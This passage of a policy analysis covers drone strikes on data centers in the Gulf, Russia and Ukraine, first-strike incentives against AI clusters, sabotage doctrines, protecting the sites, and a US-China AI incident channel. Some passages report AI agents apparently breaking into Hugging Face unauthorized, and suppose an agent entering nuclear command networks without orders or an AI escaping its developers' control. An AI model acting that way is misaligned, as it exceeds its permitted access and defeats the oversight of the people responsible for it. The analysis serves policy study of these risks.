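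Replacing the lost computing power within Russia would be difficult. Moscow reportedly had only about 50 megawatts of unused data center capacity in November, less than half the capacity of the three damaged sites. Industry sources estimated that customers were using nearly 90 percent of the country's cloud resources. President Vladimir Putin ordered private data centers to set aside 10 percent of their capacity for possible government use. Owners can keep using this capacity until the government asks for it, and then have 24 hours to hand it over.

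### Why each side attacked

The attacks could have had several motives. A retaliatory attack punishes the enemy for something it has done. A coercive attack is meant to make the enemy, or a country that helps it, change its behavior to avoid further harm. Either can also have a practical military aim, such as disrupting communications.

| Attack or threat | Attacker's stated reason | Most likely motive | Was AI the main object? |
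|---|---|---|---|
| Iran on Amazon, March and April | The sites helped American forces | Retaliatory and coercive | Probably not |
| Iran on Amazon in Bahrain, July (unconfirmed) | Response to US strikes on a nuclear power plant | Retaliatory | Probably not |
| Iran's threat to Stargate UAE | Not clear | Coercive | Possibly |
| Russia on Ukrainian data centers, September to December | The sites served the Ukrainian military | Military disruption and pressure on civilians | Probably not |
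| Ukraine on Yandex, October | Response to Russian strikes | Retaliatory | Partly |
| Ukraine on Sberbank, October | Part of the same campaign | Retaliatory, perhaps partly preventive | Possibly |

None of the attacks started a war, so none was preemptive in the strict sense. Iran was already under attack when it hit the Amazon sites, and Russia and Ukraine had been at war since 2022. If the Amazon sites were supporting American strikes, Iran may also have hoped to weaken the next one, a wartime aim that RAND distinguishes from preemption.

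Iran's attacks look coercive because hitting Amazon, an American company, in the UAE and Bahrain put pressure on both Washington and two of its partners. The UAE government had made AI central to its economic plans, so even a few hits could be expensive for it. If Iran wanted to drive Amazon out, it has not succeeded, since the company says it remains committed to its customers in both countries.

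AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain* reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards called the July strike a response to American airstrikes on the Darkhovin nuclear power plant. The plant was under construction, and the Guards stressed that it was not a military facility. Iran apparently attacked civilian infrastructure in return for what it saw as an attack on its own, and the choice of a data center had little to do with AI.

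Ukraine gave a similar reason. "We always respond in kind," Zelensky said, adding that Russia had attacked Ukrainian data centers first. A senior official told Politico that the Ukrainians wanted to show Russia they could do the same. The same report said the attacks also had a military aim, which was to disrupt Russian planning and communications. The choice of targets suggests that AI was at most part of the reason for the attacks. Sasovo and Vladimir had supercomputers, but Ukraine also hit Kaluga, a social network and the tax service. An attacker concerned mainly with Russian AI would have had little reason to hit the tax service.

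The attack on the Sberbank site is the best candidate for a preventive attack, because destroying an unfinished building disrupts future operations rather than current ones. But Ukraine could have wanted to cost Sberbank money, or to deny Russia spare computing capacity in a war that might last for years, without fearing that Russia would build AGI. Nothing in Ukraine's public statements suggests that fear. The threat to Stargate UAE is similarly ambiguous, because threatening a half-built campus of that size gives Iran leverage over the UAE whether or not Iranian leaders worry about the models it might produce.

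### Whether the attacks raised the level of the wars

The attacks made data centers a new kind of target in both wars but did not change how the wars were fought. By early April, Iran had fired more than 4,000 missiles and drones at the Gulf states, according to To Vima. The three reported to have damaged Amazon sites on March 1 were less than 0.1 percent of the total. Iran had also hit refineries, oil export terminals and tourist sites, so the UAE and the United States had many other reasons to respond.

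The July strike also followed an escalation instead of causing one. The United States and Iran had signed a memorandum in June to end the war. On July 8, the United States struck Iran, citing an attack on a commercial ship in the Strait of Hormuz, and President Trump suspended the ceasefire that day. Iran claimed the attack on Amazon almost two weeks later.

The clearest sequence of attack and reprisal was between Russia and Ukraine. Russia stepped up its attacks on data centers in September, Ukraine responded on a larger scale in October, and Russia hit another data center, in Dnipro, in December. This was escalation by RAND's definition, since a Russian minister called Ukraine's attack on Yandex "unprecedented". But both countries were already hitting each other's energy supplies, and Russia had begun hitting data centers before Ukraine retaliated, so Russia might have attacked Dnipro even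 if Ukraine had not retaliated.

Ukraine's strikes also show that a state without nuclear weapons can destroy computing infrastructure in a nuclear-armed country without provoking a nuclear response. But Ukraine had been hitting targets inside Russia for years, and Yandex was far less important to Russia's survival than the country's nuclear forces. A Chinese missile fired at an American AI cluster in peacetime would be a much greater shock.

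The Gulf attacks are more relevant to the risk for third countries. Vogt and Kollars doubted that China would attack American-owned data centers in Malaysia. Iran attacked American-owned data centers in countries that had not joined the strikes on it, but those countries hosted American bases, and Iran was already fighting for its survival. Malaysia would be a less obvious target unless American forces were also using its territory in a war over Taiwan.

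### Cheap attacks and slow recovery

The drones in these attacks are cheap compared with what they can damage. Outside estimates usually put the price of a Shahed-136 in the tens of thousands of dollars. If each costs $50,000 and only one in a hundred gets through the defenses, one hit would cost the attacker $5 million. At Epoch's price of about $38 billion per gigawatt, a new 63-megawatt AI data center would cost about $2.4 billion. If the hit ruined 5 percent of it, the owner would lose $120 million, or 24 times what the attacker had spent. That ratio is higher than the ten-to-one advantage of Soviet missiles over American bombers that alarmed Wohlstetter.

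This advantage depends on being within range. Iran could reach the Gulf with cheap drones, and Ukraine could reach European Russia. China and the United States are too far apart for this, unless one of them smuggled drones in or launched them from nearby ships.

The attacks also exposed a weakness in how companies protect their services. Suppose three data centers each have a 1 percent chance of closing in a given year because of a fire or flood. If these accidents are independent, the chance that all three will close in the same year is one in a million. That calculation doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker can choose to hit all three. AWS admitted that the damage in Bahrain was more than its system of separate zones could withstand, and Yandex's drills had assumed the loss of a single site.

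Customers fared much better when capacity was available in another country. A Russian attack on September 23 destroyed MiroHost's data center in Kyiv, but only about 5% of the company's customers had problems, because it had reserved computing power in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026, translating an article from *Scientific American*). Yandex could not prepare in the same way, because Russian law requires companies to store data in Russia. In November, some Russian companies were looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus.

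A government considering a first strike may care more about how quickly the victim can restore its services than about how long rebuilding would take. Yandex had most of its main cloud services running again within days, even though two of its buildings remained closed. If the American or Chinese navy could move its image analysis as quickly, an attacker would start a war and gain only a few days of confusion. The damage to Yandex's supercomputers probably lasted much longer, which would matter more to a government that feared a rival's future AI than to one that expected an attack that week.

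## Measures that would lower the gain from striking first

Yandex had other data centers to fall back on, so Ukraine's strikes interrupted most of its main cloud services for only a few days. Such preparation weakens the case for a first strike. In the threshold formula, a measure helps if it reduces what a state gains by striking first or what it loses by waiting. Communication can also help by keeping a government from overestimating the chance that its rival is about to attack. But some measures that reduce the fear of an imminent attack increase the fear of what a rival's AI will become, because a state cannot stop that AI by attacking data centers that would survive.

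### Protecting the sites

Spare transformers are probably the best value, because a wrecked substation could keep a site closed longer than wrecked server halls would. A government could buy transformers in a few standard designs and store them away from the sites. They would also be useful after storms, and rivals would have little reason to find them alarming.

Air defense can help even if it often fails. Suppose defenders shoot down four missiles in five, and one hit puts a site out of action. An attacker who wants a 90 percent chance of success would need 11 missiles for a single site, and about 90 to disable all five of the largest American sites. Without defenses, it would need one missile for a single site and five for all five. Firing 90 missiles at the American homeland would start a major war, so the attacker would lose the option of a quick raid. But interceptors are scarce, and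 commanders might send them to air bases first. Hendrycks and colleagues say that above-ground data centers cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles, which are very fast and can maneuver.

Burying a cluster would protect it better but cost much more, and the owner might be unable to expand the site later. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as usual and that the project could cost several hundred billion dollars. They give these figures to show that sabotage is hard to escape, but the long construction time would also weaken crisis stability. If Beijing expected an American cluster to be out of reach in three years, it would have a deadline for attacking, much as Israel did before Iraq fueled the Osirak reactor. Cheaper forms of hardening avoid most of this problem. Fire walls between server halls, for example, would limit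 damage from fire and soot without making the site immune to attack.

Backup copies of a model's weights cost very little and reduce what an attacker could gain by destroying a training cluster. The owner can encrypt the copies and store the keys elsewhere to make them less useful to a spy. A navy would also need spare chips to run its model during a battle. One way to provide them is a rule like Russia's, which requires private data centers to reserve some capacity for the government. Such a reserve would be of little use if nobody had practiced moving military work onto it.

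### Sites that others can see and sites that survive

Dispersal reduces what an attacker gains by destroying one building, but it makes monitoring harder. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 90 percent chance of finding any given site. It would have a 10 percent chance of missing a country's only site, but a 65 percent chance of missing at least one if the country had ten. The undetected site might hold only a tenth of the country's chips, too few for its largest training run but enough to run a finished model.

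Hendrycks and colleagues favor visibility because MAIM depends on each state being able to find and sabotage a rival's project. They propose several measures to keep the standoff stable:

- Governments would agree not to fortify their data centers, following the example of the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defenses.
- They would build large data centers far from cities, as nuclear powers did with missile silos.
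- They would make clear in advance how sabotage might escalate from spying to missiles, and develop better cyberattacks so that they did not need the missiles.
- Inspectors would distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. AI systems might eventually do this by examining a site's code and reporting only whether it broke the rules.
- Rivals might also share off-switches for dangerous projects.

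Inspections are the most promising of these measures, because a government has no preventive reason to bomb a cluster that it knows is only running a shopping service. Putting data centers at remote sites would save lives in a war, but it would also make an attack easier to justify. In the first case in the earlier table, reducing the harm from a mistaken attack from 40 to 30 lowers the threshold for attacking from 80 to 75 percent. Better cyberattacks would also make an attack easier to justify, and they may depend on footholds that the attacker fears losing.

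The comparison with the missile defense treaty is also weak. Washington and Moscow kept each other's retaliatory forces effective by limiting their own defenses, so neither could expect to win by striking first. An exposed data center gives its owner no similar ability to retaliate. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike. He wants the United States to hide, disperse, harden and actively defend parts of its AI infrastructure, and to have spare capacity.

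Nuclear arms control offers a model for a partial compromise. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union declared where they based their mobile missiles and could ask each other to display them for satellites, but the missiles could still leave their bases in a crisis. AI chips are much harder to move, but the work they do can shift between sites. Governments could declare every large data center and still spread the work so widely that no single site was worth attacking. This would reassure a rival that feared a secret project, but not one that wanted to be able to stop a known project.

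### Keeping hackers out of nuclear command

Giving nuclear forces their own computers and communications would reduce the dangers of entanglement. Separate warning satellites would be very expensive, but governments can keep nuclear warning software out of shared commercial data centers. Keeping older ways of sending orders as a backup would also reduce what an intruder could gain by disabling the main system.

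Separation can weaken conventional stability. A Chinese commander may now avoid attacking a shared American system for fear of provoking a nuclear response. If he knew that a cluster in Texas had no nuclear role, he might be more willing to attack it.

Governments could also promise not to break into each other's nuclear command networks. In the 2023 wargame, only teams that held an exploit against the enemy's nuclear command used nuclear weapons, so a promise that both sides kept could be very valuable. Existing rules do not clearly forbid such intrusions. In 2015, a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure through cyber operations, but an intruder may keep hidden access to a network for years without damaging it.

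A promise not to intrude would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but neither government would let foreigners search the network it most wants to protect, and an intruder who is caught can lie about who sent him. A search that finds no intruders is also weak evidence that there are none. Suppose Washington thinks there is an even chance that Beijing is breaking the promise, and American defenders would find a foothold 30 percent of the time if one existed. If they find nothing, Washington's estimate should fall only from 50 to 41 percent.

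If two governments promised to stay out of each other's nuclear networks and usually kept that promise, a violation could become more dangerous, because a rare intrusion is stronger evidence of a coming attack than a common one. An AI agent that entered a nuclear network without orders could therefore cause more alarm than it would have before the promise. The two governments would need a fast and believable way to explain an accident.

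### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for such warnings. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the idea to Chinese officials in New York on September 20 and excluded chip export controls from it. Five days later, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced the channel and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence," where the Chinese one uses "AI." The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set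 up a new AI safety* (2026).

The attack on Hugging Face shows why a channel between Washington and Beijing could be useful. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* notes that the company did not know who had broken in until OpenAI disclosed it. It quotes Stella Biderman, head of the AI nonprofit EleutherAI, as saying that if the model had been Chinese, the attack "would be considered an act of cyberwarfare". A prompt warning from Beijing that a Chinese company had lost control of an agent might keep Washington from preparing to retaliate. But OpenAI took a week to trace the attack to its own agents, and a government cannot pass on a warning until its companies give it one.

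Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States and China would first have to require AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which incidents to report to each other. Triolo thinks an AI agent's unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would have met Triolo's standard but perhaps not Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, says both countries' leaders should be told quickly about an incident involving nuclear command.

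A government could also falsely describe a deliberate intrusion as an accident. A believable warning would probably have to include details such as which computers the agent had entered and how to shut it out. Those details could reveal how a company's systems work, and Triolo says the channel's durability will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

By late November, the governments had made little visible progress on these questions. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would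 count or what should follow an alert. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that the details were still unsettled when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19.

According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account of that meeting promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The White House had used the same phrase after a summit in May. But Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the May summit and found that the governments meant different things by stability.

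Older hotlines show that a direct channel can help even hostile governments avoid misunderstandings. Washington and Moscow created theirs in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. During the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, the United States used it to explain that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged US ship, so that Soviet leaders would not think the aircraft were joining the war. But a hotline works only if the other side answers, and China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

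### Promises about targets and human control

India and Pakistan provide a precedent for a promise not to attack particular sites. In the 1980s, Pakistan feared that India would attack its nuclear program as Israel had attacked Osirak. In 1988, the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992. Neither is known to have attacked a listed site, even when they fought in 1999 and 2025. Each reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list, but the agreement remained in force.

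A similar agreement could give a government more to lose by attacking a data center in peacetime, because it would also be breaking its word. Listing the largest sites would reveal little that satellites have not already shown. However, an attack on a reactor can spread radiation across a border, so neighbors share a reason for restraint that does not apply to data centers. Governments would also find the promise hardest to keep when a rival's cluster seemed close to a decisive breakthrough. In wartime, neither government would want to spare a cluster that was guiding enemy missiles, so an agreement might have to cover only peacetime or only civilian sites.

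In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Bessent said Trump and Xi had reached a broader understanding that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that this understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it.

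The agreements differ in how easily one side could tell that the other had broken them.

| Agreement | Form | Would the other side notice a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | Signed memorandum | Yes, if a message went unanswered |
| India–Pakistan, 1988 | Signed agreement with yearly lists | Yes for an attack, not necessarily for an unlisted site |
| Biden–Xi, 2024 | Public statement after a meeting | Probably not |
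| US–China AI incident channel, 2026 | Statements by both governments | Only if it discovered the incident another way |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Unwritten, described by Bessent | Probably not |

Human control could make an accidental war less likely, though it would not change what a first strike would gain. The weaker state would have to give up the most, because it may want automatic retaliation for fear of losing its leaders in a first strike. The person in control may also approve whatever the software suggests. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

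### Riding out the race instead of threatening sabotage

In nuclear strategy, a force that can ride out an attack can absorb it and still respond. Frelinger and Mueller apply a similar idea to AI in their AGI Rideout strategy. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. It would aim to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes and to keep future leaders' options open, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

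Resilience reduces what China could gain by attacking American AI. The countermeasures would give American leaders less reason to start a preventive war, because the United States would lose less if China reached AGI first.

China might still see the strategy as a threat. A system built to find missile launchers that a Chinese AI might use could also help the United States destroy China's nuclear forces. China would also lose its ability to stop an American AI project and would be no safer in return. The strategy would be more stable if China could survive an attack too, so Washington might have to accept or even encourage Chinese resilience, as one business partner in Schelling's example buys a padlock for the other. Even then, resilient data centers would not protect China from an American AI that had escaped its developers' control.

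Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", would combine resilience with formal promises by the two countries not to attack each other's AI progress, better intelligence about rival programs, and enough American investment to avoid falling far behind. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, without suddenly giving either country total dominance. He thinks the more likely danger is a series of separate threats, such as terrorists making a pathogen or an AI system causing harm on its own, which bombing a rival's data centers would not remove.

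This argument depends heavily on AI progress being gradual. If AI research accelerated as quickly as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, resilience could protect a state while it gained a decisive lead. Mazarr concedes that governments might act dangerously if they believed, even wrongly, that this was happening. Parts of his plan also conflict, because the United States would try to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while concealing some of its own.

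He also accepts that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises alone. Beijing would have particular reason to doubt an American promise after CNAS recommended planning for ways to block a Chinese AGI project. A promise not to attack is easier to believe when an attack would achieve little, so resilience may have to come before promises.
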